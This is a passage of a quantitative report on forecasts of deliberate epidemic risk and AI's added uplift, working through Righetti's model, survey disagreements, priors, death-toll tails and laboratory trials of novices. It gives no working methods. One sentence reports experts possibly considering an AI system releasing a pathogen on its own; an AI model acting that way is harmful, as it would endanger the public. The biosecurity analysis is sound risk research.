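The last condition is the least disputed of the three. Righetti thinks an outbreak would be very hard to contain once several people had caught the virus. Some experts replied that governments can stop an outbreak before it goes global, while others saw Covid-19 as evidence that they often can't. One of his reviewers pointed out that in most accidental releases, the virus has not spread far.

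The chance of identifying a suitable design probably depends on the attacker's training. Suppose the take-off probability is 30% for people with biology doctorates and 10% for everyone else, instead of Righetti's 20% for all attackers. The baseline risk is then about 0.20% a year, slightly above his estimate, but the risk in his first AI scenario falls from 1.14% to 0.81%. AI therefore multiplies the risk by four instead of seven (own arithmetic). The take-off probability cancels out of this ratio only if it is the same for all attackers. Here the ratio falls because AI mainly adds less skilled attackers, whose releases are assumed to be less likely to cause an epidemic.

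### Is a suitable agent already known?

The 40% is the most contested of the three probabilities. Righetti quotes a 2016 review by Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, which concluded that nobody can predict from animal studies exactly how fast a virus would spread among people. It was therefore impossible to tell whether published research already describes a strain that could cause a pandemic. Righetti's interviewees agreed that the answer is unknown, though their views on it differed.

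FRI asked in its 2025 survey whether such a design exists. Answers had two peaks among both the experts and the superforecasters, with some people in each group thinking it likely and others unlikely. A median is a poor summary of a distribution like this because it can fall between the peaks, where there are few answers.

The wording may explain part of the split. Some respondents who gave a probability above 95% cited past pandemic strains, including Covid-19, as proof that suitable designs exist. But a strain that caused one pandemic might not cause another today, because many people may now be immune to it.

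Some respondents also allowed for public health measures, as FRI had intended, while others did not. The question concerned the effective reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1. If a virus had a reproduction number of 1.5 without measures, and measures prevented 40% of infections, the number would fall to 0.9 (own arithmetic). Two respondents who agreed on these figures could still give opposite answers if only one of them allowed for the measures.

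For these reasons, Righetti gives the survey little weight and relies mainly on private conversations with experts. He reasonably leaves out much of the detail because it is sensitive, so readers can't check this input as they can check his count of biology PhDs.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that a suitable design is known, another gives 95%, and both accept Righetti's other two probabilities. Their take-off probabilities would be 2% and 38%, and their baseline estimates would be about 0.015% and 0.29% a year, a 19-fold difference (own arithmetic). Righetti's interval for the take-off probability spans only a factor of four.

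His interval of 10% to 40% also fits poorly with his 40% estimate. If there is a 60% chance that no known design would work, the take-off probability is most likely close to zero and otherwise about 40%, so the interval leaves out the likelier case. The interval makes more sense if he means that any particular design has a 40% chance of working, so that some attackers would choose one that works and others would not.

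The difference between these readings grows with the number of attacks. In his first AI scenario, attacks happen roughly once every 19 years, or about five times a century. If each attack independently has a 16% chance of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic is 58%. If all five depend on the same unknown fact, the chance is 37%, because there is a 60% chance that none of them could cause one (own arithmetic).

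### The average epidemic and the largest ones

Nobody has yet caused a deliberate epidemic, so estimates of the death toll come mostly from natural ones. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a global record of epidemics since 1600 in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They measured intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the length of the epidemic. They found that, at the high end, the chance of exceeding a given intensity follows a power law with an exponent of −0.71, so epidemics ten times as intense are about a fifth as common (own arithmetic). This slow decline makes extreme epidemics more likely than shorter records had suggested.

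Righetti takes an average of 2.2 million deaths a year from that study and 1.5 million a year from a 2023 paper by Glennerster and colleagues, who used only modern data and cut off the tail at a billion deaths. He assumes that an epidemic lasts two years, which gives averages of 4.4 million and 3 million deaths per epidemic (own arithmetic). A 2016 study by Fan and colleagues, based on the influenza pandemics of the 20th century, implies about 20 million.

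Excluding the Fan study, most of the averages Righetti compares are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. They fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he also excludes epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, so a large part of the average comes from extremely rare events. Elsewhere, Righetti gives an average of 300,000 deaths from Marani and colleagues' historical data, but this may be closer to the size of a typical epidemic than to a true average.

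A simplified distribution shows why the cutoff matters so much. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5 and a minimum of 10,000 deaths, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is:

P = (10,000 / x)^0.5

Half of all epidemics in this distribution kill fewer than 40,000 people, but the mean death toll is infinite unless the calculation excludes epidemics above some cap. With a cap, the mean is the square root of the product of 10,000 and the cap. The table applies this formula to a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic (own arithmetic).

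| Largest epidemic included | Mean deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 320,000 | 470 |
| 100 million deaths | 1 million | 1,500 |
| 1 billion deaths | 3.2 million | 4,700 |
| 8 billion deaths | 8.9 million | 13,400 |

When the cap rises from 100 million to 1 billion, the newly included epidemics make up only about 0.7% of the total but account for over two thirds of the new mean. Two people could agree on the chance of an epidemic and the size of a typical one, and still differ almost 30-fold on expected deaths because they chose different caps. The exponent of 0.5 makes this effect somewhat stronger than the historical data suggest. With an exponent of 0.71, the same increase in the cap would about double the mean instead of tripling it (own arithmetic).

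Righetti doesn't set a cap in his main estimate, but his interval of 100,000 to 10 million deaths limits the influence of very high death tolls, much as a cap would. In a lognormal distribution with that interval, only about one epidemic in 2,000 kills more than 100 million people, and such epidemics contribute about 3% of the mean. In the Pareto example, one epidemic in 100 kills that many (own arithmetic).

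In his instructions to reviewers, he similarly warns that some distributions, such as a lognormal from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, can give too much weight to the largest epidemics. The mean of that distribution is 2.7 million deaths, but cutting it off at 10 million reduces the mean to 1.7 million. His model uses the same interval, so trimming it as he advises would lower the estimated death toll by about a third.

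### Are natural epidemics a fair guide?

Natural epidemics start by chance, but an attacker chooses the agent, which Righetti notes could raise or lower the death toll. Someone who wants to kill people would avoid the mildest agents, but might choose one that is easy to make over a deadlier one. He treats the two effects as roughly cancelling out.

Pannu and colleagues argue that the natural record may understate how dangerous pathogens can be, because evolution tends to favour those that coexist with their hosts. A pathogen that is too deadly may do less well over the long term. They cite a 2006 report by the US National Academies, which considered it reasonable to expect that people could engineer agents "far worse than any observed naturally."

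This argument concerns what somebody could eventually make, not what an attacker is likely to make. It applies best to well-funded programmes that can design and test new pathogens. It is much weaker for a lone actor copying a known virus, because the death toll would depend on what nature or other researchers had already produced. A model that uses the natural record for both kinds of attacker could be about right for the lone actor and far too low for the well-funded programme.

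Righetti's reviewers gave reasons to expect a lower death toll. If scientists knew the genetic sequence from the start, they might develop a vaccine faster than they did for Covid-19. One reviewer argued that a similar virus appearing within ten years of that pandemic would meet a similar response, and saw no reason for it to kill several times as many people. In FRI's survey, forecasters, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical distribution implies. This suggests that few of them would use the full historical tail, but it isn't independent support for Righetti's choice of interval.

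Other reviewers expected a higher toll, at least from skilled attackers. Several thought a biologist would be more likely to choose a dangerous virus and keep it dangerous while growing it. One expected biologists with doctorates to cause a hundred to a thousand times as much harm as science graduates.

That view would greatly change the estimated effect of AI. Suppose an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average if someone with a biology PhD starts it, and 25,000 if anyone else does. In Righetti's first AI scenario, expected deaths then roughly double, from about 3,000 to 6,200 a year, even though the chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold. Nearly all of the added deaths come from the assumption that AI also helps people with biology PhDs (own arithmetic).

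The same belief may help explain why the subject experts' median for expected deaths rose much less in this scenario than their median for the chance of an epidemic. Experts would answer this way if they thought AI would mostly add epidemics started by less skilled attackers, and that these would be less deadly.

### If AI helps people find new agents

In Righetti's second scenario, AI or another technology also helps people discover pandemic-capable pathogens. The scenario requires a team of experts, working in a secure setting, to produce a design that most members of a government-appointed panel judge likely to be comparable to Covid-19. He sets the threshold at a greater than one-in-three chance that the reproduction number would be above 1 in a population without immunity.

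| Quantity | First AI scenario | With discovery of new agents |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Take-off probability | 20% (10% to 40%) | 30% (10% to 60%) |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 10 million (0.1 to 100 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Expected deaths a year | 14,000 | 52,000 |

Discovering new agents raises the chance of an epidemic by about a quarter but nearly quadruples expected deaths, mostly because the epidemics are more severe. Looking only at the probability of an epidemic would therefore miss most of the effect.

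The central values in the table imply a sixfold increase in expected deaths. The published increase is smaller because it compares medians. With lognormal inputs, the median take-off probability rises 1.2-fold and the median death toll 3.2-fold, for a combined increase of 3.9-fold, close to the published result. The mean death toll rises more, from 2.7 million to about 29 million, and using means throughout, expected deaths would rise about 14-fold. Two thirds of the new mean death toll comes from epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, which make up only 5% of the distribution (own arithmetic).

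The subject experts expected the same pattern but a larger effect on deaths. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.6% to 0.8% a year, and for expected deaths from 7,000 to 68,000. Together, these imply that the average epidemic becomes about seven times as deadly (own arithmetic). No larger group has given a comparable figure. Righetti says in his main text that the result is similar to answers in FRI's 2025 survey, but he says in his appendix that the survey had no equivalent question.

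People who doubt that a pandemic-capable design is already known tend to give lower estimates of the current risk, so AI that can discover new agents would raise their estimates the most. One reviewer left the forecast unchanged because they thought an existing agent already met the condition. In the earlier example, the forecaster who put the chance of a known design at 5% had a take-off probability of 2%, so raising the take-off probability to 30% would increase the risk 15-fold. The forecaster who put the chance at 95% already had a take-off probability of 38%, so the risk would increase only in severity (own arithmetic).

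Many of Righetti's interviewees thought a lone actor was unlikely to find a new pandemic-capable pathogen, since even professional research groups struggle to do so. Some said this could change if researchers could better predict how viruses spread, though that would be a major scientific advance. Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a shortage of high-quality biological data still limited specialised AI models, and that it was hard to predict what combinations of AI tools and automated laboratories might achieve.

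A discovery would also spread differently from laboratory skill. An AI system that coaches novices has to help each one separately, and each may still fail. Once a dangerous design is public, it is available to everyone at once, and withdrawing the AI system that produced it would not make it secret again. Pannu and colleagues note that groups and countries, not just individuals, could use such information. Righetti's estimate of 52,000 deaths a year counts only attacks by lone actors, although better-equipped attackers would be more likely to turn a new design into a working virus.

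## What can be inferred from a history without such an attack?

Righetti had to take his death tolls from natural epidemics because there is no known case of anyone outside a government starting an epidemic on purpose. Some people see the absence of cases as evidence that the risk is tiny, and others think it shows very little. The arithmetic mostly supports the second view, because a few decades without such an attack make high yearly probabilities implausible but hardly help to distinguish between low ones.

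### Fifty quiet years

Suppose a 50-year record contains no events. Statisticians have several rules for turning this into a yearly probability (the calculations here are this report's own). The 95% upper bound is about 6% a year, the probability at which 50 quiet years would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary event and one imaginary quiet year to the record, which gives 1 in 52, or 1.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point when little is known, adds half of each, which gives 0.5 in 51, or about 1%.

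A forecaster who applied only Laplace's rule would be in the top quarter of FRI's panel of 77, whose lower and upper quartiles were 0.005% and 1%. Anyone who gives a much lower figure must be relying on something besides the 50 years without such an attack.

Going 50 years without an attack is only weak evidence for choosing between those quartiles. If the true rate is 0.005% a year, the chance of 50 quiet years is 0.99995⁵⁰, or 99.75%. If it is 1%, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The quiet years therefore favor the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of about 1.65 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a 62% chance. Someone who initially thought 1% ten times as likely would still think it six times as likely. It would take about 300 quiet years for the likelihood ratio to reach 20 to 1 (own arithmetic).

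A single epidemic in 50 years would favour the 1% rate by about 120 to 1. High rates are easy to reject, since at 10% a year the chance of 50 years without an epidemic is only 0.5%. FRI's median of 0.3% is consistent with the record, with an 86% chance of no epidemics over the same period (own arithmetic).

The historical record constrains estimates of attacks slightly more than estimates of epidemics. Righetti's interval for the yearly chance of a lone-actor attack extends to 8%, and at that rate the chance of no attack in 50 years would be only 1.5% (own arithmetic). This could justify lowering the top of his interval. But he is estimating the present rate, which may be higher than the past one, and a release that infected few people might never have been detected.

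### Where the prior comes from

A prior is the view someone holds before looking at the record. Laplace's rule amounts to a prior in which every yearly probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so a rate between 50% and 51% is as plausible as one below 1%. Someone who is unsure of the order of magnitude might instead treat each tenfold range between one in a million and one in ten as equally likely. The table compares the results of the two priors after 50 years without an attack (own arithmetic).

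| Prior | Average estimate of the yearly rate | Chance that the rate is below 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities equally likely (Laplace) | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys | 1.0% | 6% |
| Each factor of ten from one in a million to one in ten equally likely | 0.2% | 42% |

The estimates differ almost tenfold even though they use the same record. Laplace's rule nearly rules out the view of the lowest quarter of FRI's respondents, while the last prior gives that view almost a 50% chance of being right.

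The estimates also depend on the period chosen. Counting a full century without such an attack roughly halves the estimates from Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior, to 1% and 0.5%. Counting only the 14 years since 2012, when the gene-editing tool CRISPR arrived, raises them to 6% and 3% (own arithmetic). A shorter record gives a higher estimate only because there is less evidence to move it away from the prior.

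The years before modern biotechnology are still evidence about motives, because people who wanted to cause mass death could have tried with the means of the time. They are much weaker evidence about what people could do with present tools. A forecaster who thinks intent is the main limit on attacks has reason to count the older years, and one who thinks ability is the main limit has reason to discount them. Participants in the 2022 tournament, the XPT, also disagreed about this, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that they were unsure which period to use for laboratory escapes and for biological weapons.

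### Starting from ordinary terrorism

Another way to form a prior is to extrapolate from past attacks to larger ones. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and fitted curves to the rest. They then used the curves to calculate the probability of at least one attack of that size over the 40 years.

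Clauset and Woodard estimated the probability of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 between 1968 and 2007 at 11% to 35%, depending on the curve they fitted to the death tolls. The next largest attack in their database killed about 500 people. They got a similar probability when they used only attacks up to 1998. An analyst looking for an attack the size of 9/11 in 1998 would have found none, but the pattern of smaller attacks already showed that one was plausible.

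The main curve is a power law, in which attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. The database has about 330 deadly attacks a year, and roughly 8% of them kill at least ten people. Extending the curve from ten deaths to 100,000 gives a yearly probability of about 0.007%, close to the lower quartile of FRI's panel. Varying the slope within its stated margin of error gives a range of 0.003% to 0.017% (own arithmetic).

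This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, since 100,000 deaths is 36 times the toll of the largest attack in the database, which killed 2,749 people. Two other curves fitted the attacks about as well as the power law did. They gave lower probabilities for an attack with 2,749 deaths and fall faster at higher tolls, so they would give much less than 0.007% for 100,000. The power law's estimate also rises with the number of attacks, to 0.04% at 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about the level of 2007 (own arithmetic).

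A larger problem is that most of these attacks involved bombs, fire or guns. A contagious disease can kill more people each week, while a bomb stops killing soon after it explodes, so there is little reason to expect bombings to show how often epidemics will happen. Clauset and Woodard found that unconventional weapons have a heavier tail, meaning that a larger share of such attacks are very deadly. They add that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at all sizes, which outweighs the heavier tail in the historical record. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also objects to predicting rare events from history alone.

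### Starting from failures

A forecaster could also count people who tried to make biological weapons and failed, or who might have tried if it had been easier. Righetti cites a survey of the 20th century that found 14 cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom acquired one. The survey was not limited to viruses. For viruses, his sources mention Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski as possible cases.

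Two such cases in 50 years average one every 25 years. If both had released a virus, and each release had a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly rate would be 0.8%. If only one in ten people like them would have got as far as a release, it would be 0.08% (own arithmetic). This method uses more of the history than a count of zero does, but the answer depends on guesses about what people would have done in circumstances that never existed. Aum's record can support a high guess, because the group had money, scientists and the will to kill, or a low one, because its attempts at biological weapons failed anyway.

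The XPT's participants also argued over which past events to count. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected uses of biological weapons, or cases where someone would have used one if they could have obtained it. Most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question, so their base rate (the frequency of past events) was usually zero. For state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War. Some also included the siege of Caffa in 1346, which may have brought plague to Europe, though several historians doubt that it mattered much.

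Starting from ordinary terrorism gives an annual probability of about 0.007%. Applying Laplace's rule to 50 years without such an attack gives 1.9%, about 270 times as much (own arithmetic). Both methods are defensible, and their results differ by as much as the quartiles of FRI's panel. People who agree on every historical fact could therefore end up that far apart, though this doesn't prove that the respondents used these methods.

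### If accidents count

FRI's question covers accidents as well as attacks, so its respondents may not have started from a record of zero events. Two outbreaks in the past 50 years could qualify. Righetti lists the 1977 influenza outbreak as a potential accidental release, and people still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Covid-19 easily passed FRI's threshold, and the next table assumes that the 1977 outbreak did too (own arithmetic).

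| View of the two outbreaks | Events in 50 years | Simple rate | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| One caused by people | 1 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Both caused by people | 2 | 4% | 4.9% |

Few people are certain how either outbreak began, so a forecaster might count each as a fraction of an event, as the XPT did for laboratory escapes. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024), as quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a group of superforecasters gave Covid-19 a 74% chance of a natural origin, a 25% chance of a laboratory leak and a 1% chance of some other origin. Counting Covid-19 as a quarter of an event and ignoring the 1977 outbreak gives a rate of 0.5% a year, above FRI's median of 0.3%. Adding the 1977 outbreak as half an event (an invented figure) raises the rate to 1.5% (own arithmetic).

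An estimate of 0.005% a year is hard to reach by simple division. It implies 0.0025 events over 50 years, so a forecaster using this method would have to be 99.75% sure that neither outbreak came from human activity (own arithmetic). A forecaster who thinks laboratories have become much safer, or who has other strong reasons to expect a low rate, could defend the estimate more easily.

This reasoning can become circular. Good Judgment says its superforecasters often judged the origin of Covid-19 by comparing how often pandemics have come from animals and from laboratories. They acknowledged that the rate of laboratory leaks in the short era of synthetic biology is not well established. A forecaster who uses a low leak rate to conclude that Covid-19 was natural, and then cites its natural origin as evidence for a low leak rate, has counted the same assumption twice.

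It is unclear how much this affected FRI's results, because Parry and colleagues do not report what respondents thought about past outbreaks. The XPT provides some direct evidence that forecasters raise the issue, since its participants disagreed about whether to include suspected laboratory escapes and near misses. But nobody has shown that the issue accounts for the spread in FRI's panel.

Neither outbreak belongs in the record for Righetti's estimate, which covers only deliberate attacks, but both could affect the estimate indirectly. Some of his interviewees said that the take-off probability should depend partly on whether the 1977 outbreak and other suspected leaks were in fact leaks, since a confirmed leak would show that a virus released from a laboratory can start an epidemic.

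### Warnings and changing conditions

Sceptics point out that specialists have warned of biological terrorism for decades without a large attack following. This counts against the more alarming warnings. If someone predicted in 2006 that such an attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, their prediction implied only a 12% chance of the next 20 years passing without one. But a prediction of 1% a year implied an 82% chance (own arithmetic), so a warning can be right even if no attack follows for a long time.

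The usual reply to the sceptics is that hardly anyone could make such a weapon during the years without an attack. Righetti notes that the most common explanation for the lack of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, which is also part of why people rarely attempt it. If so, the record should count for less as biology becomes easier. If the risk has doubled every decade, the past 50 years provide only as much evidence about the present as 14 years at today's level. The absence of an attack would then be just 1.15 times as likely if the current annual rate were 0.005% as it would be if the rate were 1% (own arithmetic).

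The period with capable AI is shorter still. OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team of virologists on the VCT in April 2025, about 18 months ago. Eighteen months without an attack favour the lower of these two rates by only 1.015 to 1, which is almost no evidence (own arithmetic). An attack that takes a year to prepare might not have happened yet even if someone had started right away.

The sceptics' best answer is that a weak record does not support a high estimate either. Anyone who dismisses the past because conditions have changed needs separate evidence that they have changed enough to matter. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples of unfulfilled predictions about earlier technologies also form a record. Suppose, for illustration, that five technologies had prompted the same warning and none had led to an attack. Under Laplace's rule, the sixth would have a 1 in 7 chance of leading to one.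 That is a good reason to doubt any particular warning but not to ignore it, since a 1 in 7 chance of a large rise in risk would still justify precautions.

Those who expect change can reply that nearly everyone already adjusts the historical rate when forecasting natural epidemics. XPT teams most often put the historical rate of natural pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several noted that this implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters gave a much lower figure, usually because medicine has improved. To be consistent, a forecaster who accepts that argument must also consider whether technology has changed the risk of deliberate epidemics. The size of that adjustment is harder to judge, because there is a long record of medicine reducing deaths from disease but no record of how biotechnology affects epidemic terrorism.

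### Do superforecasters rely more on the record?

One explanation for the gap between superforecasters and biorisk experts is that superforecasters start from base rates, while experts think about what could go wrong. Several XPT questions allow a rough test of this explanation. Only the 0.3 figure in the table was calculated for this report, and it assumes one such attack per century.

| XPT question | Historical record alone | Superforecasters' median | Biorisk experts' median |
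|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that nobody engineered kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 20–24% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| State attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, by 2050 | About 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Non-state attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| State attacks with over 100,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Non-state attacks with over 100,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |

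The explanation fits only the two questions about attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, where the superforecasters were closer to the historical record than the experts were. Even on those questions, they expected one such attack by a non-state actor in 28 years, although none had ever happened. Their forecasts for natural pathogens departed further from the record than the experts' did. For the largest attacks, only the experts' median matched the historical count of zero.

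Different expectations about how conditions will change don't explain the gap either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* derives yearly rates from the XPT forecasts for engineered pathogens. For 2023–2030, the superforecasters' rate is 0.04% and the experts' is 0.18%. For 2030–2050, the rates are 0.06% and 0.35%. Both groups expected the risk to rise, the experts somewhat more steeply. But the experts' estimate was already 4.5 times as high in the first period, and only about six times as high in the second (own arithmetic).

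Part of this difference may come from how the XPT recruited its experts. Some came through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than biosecurity specialists in general. The organisers also suggest that the experts may have been considering routes to catastrophe that the tournament did not ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself, which no historical count would cover.

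In the 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited its experts differently, the two groups gave similar answers. Disagreement was larger within the groups than between them. The 15 people in the later panel who best predicted the laboratory trial, ten of them superforecasters, still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak.

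## Which disagreements could evidence settle, and by how much would it narrow the range?

Evidence can settle a disagreement only if it measures something people disagree about. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial already had a fair idea of what novices could do, so another trial of novices would probably not narrow the range of their outbreak forecasts. One way to test whether evidence could settle a disagreement is to ask whether two analysts with the same data would still give different answers.

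A disagreement between forecasters is factual if they would agree given the same data, and evidence could settle it if someone can collect that data. Forecasters who would still differ are either modelling the same facts in different ways or answering different questions.

| Disagreement | Would analysts with the same data still differ? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| How many people have the training and money | Slightly, over how to extend US figures to the world | Measurable now |
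| How often novices or biologists succeed in a laboratory, with and without AI | Little, if the trial is large enough | Measurable now |
| How long people persist | Somewhat, because volunteers are not attackers | Measurable now, but only indirectly |
| How often DNA-synthesis companies stop a suspicious order | Little | Measurable now |
| How many people have tried to start an epidemic | Little, but much of the data is in police and intelligence files | Factual but hidden |
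| Whether a known design could cause an epidemic | No, but nobody can safely run the test | Factual but hidden |
| Whether more people would try if success became easier | Probably, because there would be so few cases | Factual but too rare to observe |
| How deadly the very largest epidemics would be | Yes, because history contains so few | Factual but too rare to observe |
| Which prior to start from, and which years of history to count | Yes | Modelling choice |
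| Whether to treat the stages of an attack as independent | Yes, until someone follows the same people through several stages | Modelling choice |
| Whether accidents, states and economic damage count | Yes, because they are answering different questions | Definition |
| Whether "the risk from AI" means the total or AI's addition | Yes, for the same reason | Definition |

Whether a disagreement comes from facts or modelling choices depends on how much data there is. The choice of prior has a large effect on an estimate after 50 years without an attack, but it would hardly matter if deliberate epidemics were as common as earthquakes. Shared data also can't settle a disagreement if it doesn't cover the point in dispute. Fouchier and his critics used mostly the same accident data, but their estimates still differed by a factor of about 40 million because the data did not show how well his precautions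 worked.

Righetti grades the evidence for each input to his model. He rates it high for the number of people and for deaths per epidemic, medium for perseverance and operational success, and low for laboratory success, the attempt rate and the take-off probability. Laboratory success is the only one of the three inputs with low ratings that researchers can measure openly.

### Two analysts, 180-fold apart

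Suppose two analysts use the GovAI model to estimate the yearly chance that someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology causes an epidemic. Both put the chance of operational success at 65% but differ on everything else (own arithmetic).

| Input | Analyst A | Analyst B | Gap | Righetti's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80,000 | 240,000 | 3-fold | 40,000 to 400,000 |
| Laboratory success | 10% | 30% | 3-fold | 5% to 50% |
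| Attempts per million people a year | 0.1 | 1 | 10-fold | 0.03 to 3 |
| Take-off probability | 15% | 30% | 2-fold | 10% to 40% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.0078% | 1.4% | 180-fold | |

Analyst A expects such an epidemic about once in 13,000 years, and analyst B about once in 70 years. All their input values lie inside the model's 90% intervals, so neither holds an extreme view on any single input. Yet their estimates are almost as far apart as the quartiles of FRI's panel.

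Degree records, employment data and income figures could largely settle the number of people, which would cut the gap between the analysts' final estimates from 180-fold to 60-fold. A laboratory trial with trained biologists could then cut it to 20-fold. The attempt rate is harder to settle, but if government records reduced that disagreement from tenfold to threefold, the final estimates would differ sixfold. That includes the twofold gap over take-off, which would remain because nobody can release a virus to find out who is right.

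Settling only the attempt rate would leave an 18-fold gap between the estimates, and settling both the number of people and laboratory success instead would leave a slightly larger one (own arithmetic).

These figures assume that both analysts use the measured results without adjusting them. In practice, analyst A might cut a measured success rate by a quarter because attackers have to work in secret, while analyst B might raise it by half because attackers can take longer than eight weeks. Their estimates of laboratory success would still differ twofold, and the overall gap would be 40-fold instead of 20-fold (own arithmetic).

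The same is true of a single analyst's uncertainty. Learning the exact number of people and the exact chances of laboratory and operational success would narrow the model's 360-fold range for biology PhDs to about 120-fold. Reducing the range for the attempt rate from 100-fold to tenfold would narrow it more, to about 75-fold. Doing both would leave a 15-fold range (own arithmetic).

### Moving the median or closing the gap

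In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast rose only about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.3%, when the hypothetical success rate of novices with AI was raised from 5% to 50%. By comparison, the panel's upper quartile was 200 times its lower quartile.

The results that forecasters expect would change the risk forecast much less. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat (quartiles 6% and 7.5%) and 11% in 2030 (quartiles 8% and 15%). If the risk forecast rises in a straight line between the two hypothetical results, an increase in novice success from 7% to 11% would raise it from about 0.34% to 0.43% (own arithmetic). A repeat trial would therefore change estimates much only if its result surprised people, as the first one did.

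A change in the median also doesn't show whether people now agree more. If analysts A and B both quadruple their estimates after a striking result, they are still 180-fold apart. A trial narrows the gap between estimates only if people expected different results or disagree about what a result means. Suppose everyone at FRI's lower quartile had expected 5% of novices to succeed, everyone at the upper quartile had expected 50%, and these expectations affected their risk forecasts in the same way as they affected the median. Learning the true rate would then reduce the gap from 200-fold to about 46-fold (own arithmetic). This probably overstates the narrowing, because the risk forecasts of those who predicted the trial most accurately had quartiles more than 70-fold apart.

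### How much each kind of evidence could change

The next table shows how far the GovAI baseline of 0.15% a year would move if a study showed that one input was at the bottom or top of its range, with the other inputs held at their central values. The calculations are our own.

| Evidence | Input it informs | Yearly chance of an epidemic | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Science graduates' laboratory success, 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.25% | Little, if the tasks are harmless |
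| Laboratory trial with trained biologists | PhDs' laboratory success, 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.33% | Advanced work could reveal dangerous methods |
| Perseverance study | Share of science graduates who continue through each doubling of time, 35% to 70% | 0.13% to 0.20% | Little |
| Audit of DNA-synthesis screening | Operational success in all groups | 0.09% to 0.28% | Details could help people evade screening |
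| Records of foiled plots | Attempt rates in all groups | 0.016% to 1.6% | Secret sources, and cases few enough to identify |
| Clearer survey questions | None directly | No change | Little |

These ranges are upper limits on how much a study could narrow the estimate, since a real study would leave some uncertainty about the input. Only the attempt rate can move the baseline by more than about a factor of five.

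### Laboratory trials

The 2025 trial has already reduced one disagreement. According to METR, experts had differed widely on how many novices would succeed without AI. Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 15% (own arithmetic). The superforecasters' median forecast of 8% is within that interval, while the virologists' 30% is well above it.

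The trial also challenged some beliefs about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing human cells hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Many more of the internet group succeeded than expected. DNA assembly and virus production, however, were harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. Anyone who argues that tacit knowledge blocks novices therefore has to specify which tasks it blocks.

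A repeat with current models would help show whether bad advice or a lack of manual skill held the 2025 participants back. If AI raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 6.6% to 21.6%, researchers would need about 65 people in each group, fewer than took part in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a 10-point rise, the size in Righetti's first AI scenario, would require about 125 in each group (own arithmetic). That scenario requires novices to complete the whole process of making an influenza virus, so a 10-point rise on the separate core tasks would not meet it.

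A repeat could also show whether the gap between results on computer tasks and in the laboratory is closing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a 95% interval of 2.63-fold to 6.87-fold for the improvement in accuracy. For a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues reported an interval of 0.74-fold to 2.62-fold. The intervals do not overlap, although the studies measured success differently and used different participants. If newer models also produced a fourfold improvement in the laboratory, people who dismiss computer-based results would have to reconsider.

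Larger samples would help most with moderate effects. The 2025 trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a 500-person trial would cost roughly $6.2 million if costs rose in proportion (own arithmetic). It might cost less because, according to METR's post on the trial, most costs are fixed and adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. METR suggests that AI companies could fund trials jointly or government AI safety institutes could run them, and describes a continuous trial that would recruit new participants as new models came out.

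Researchers can also learn more from the same number of people by recording how far each person gets. When Hong and colleagues did this, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people reach later steps. But partial progress is weaker evidence about an attack, because an attacker who completes most of the steps still has no virus.

A larger trial could also measure how much ability varies. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to grow cells successfully. If researchers followed the same people through all the tasks, they could estimate how strongly success at one step predicts success at the next. Analysts could then use a measured correlation instead of assuming the steps are independent.

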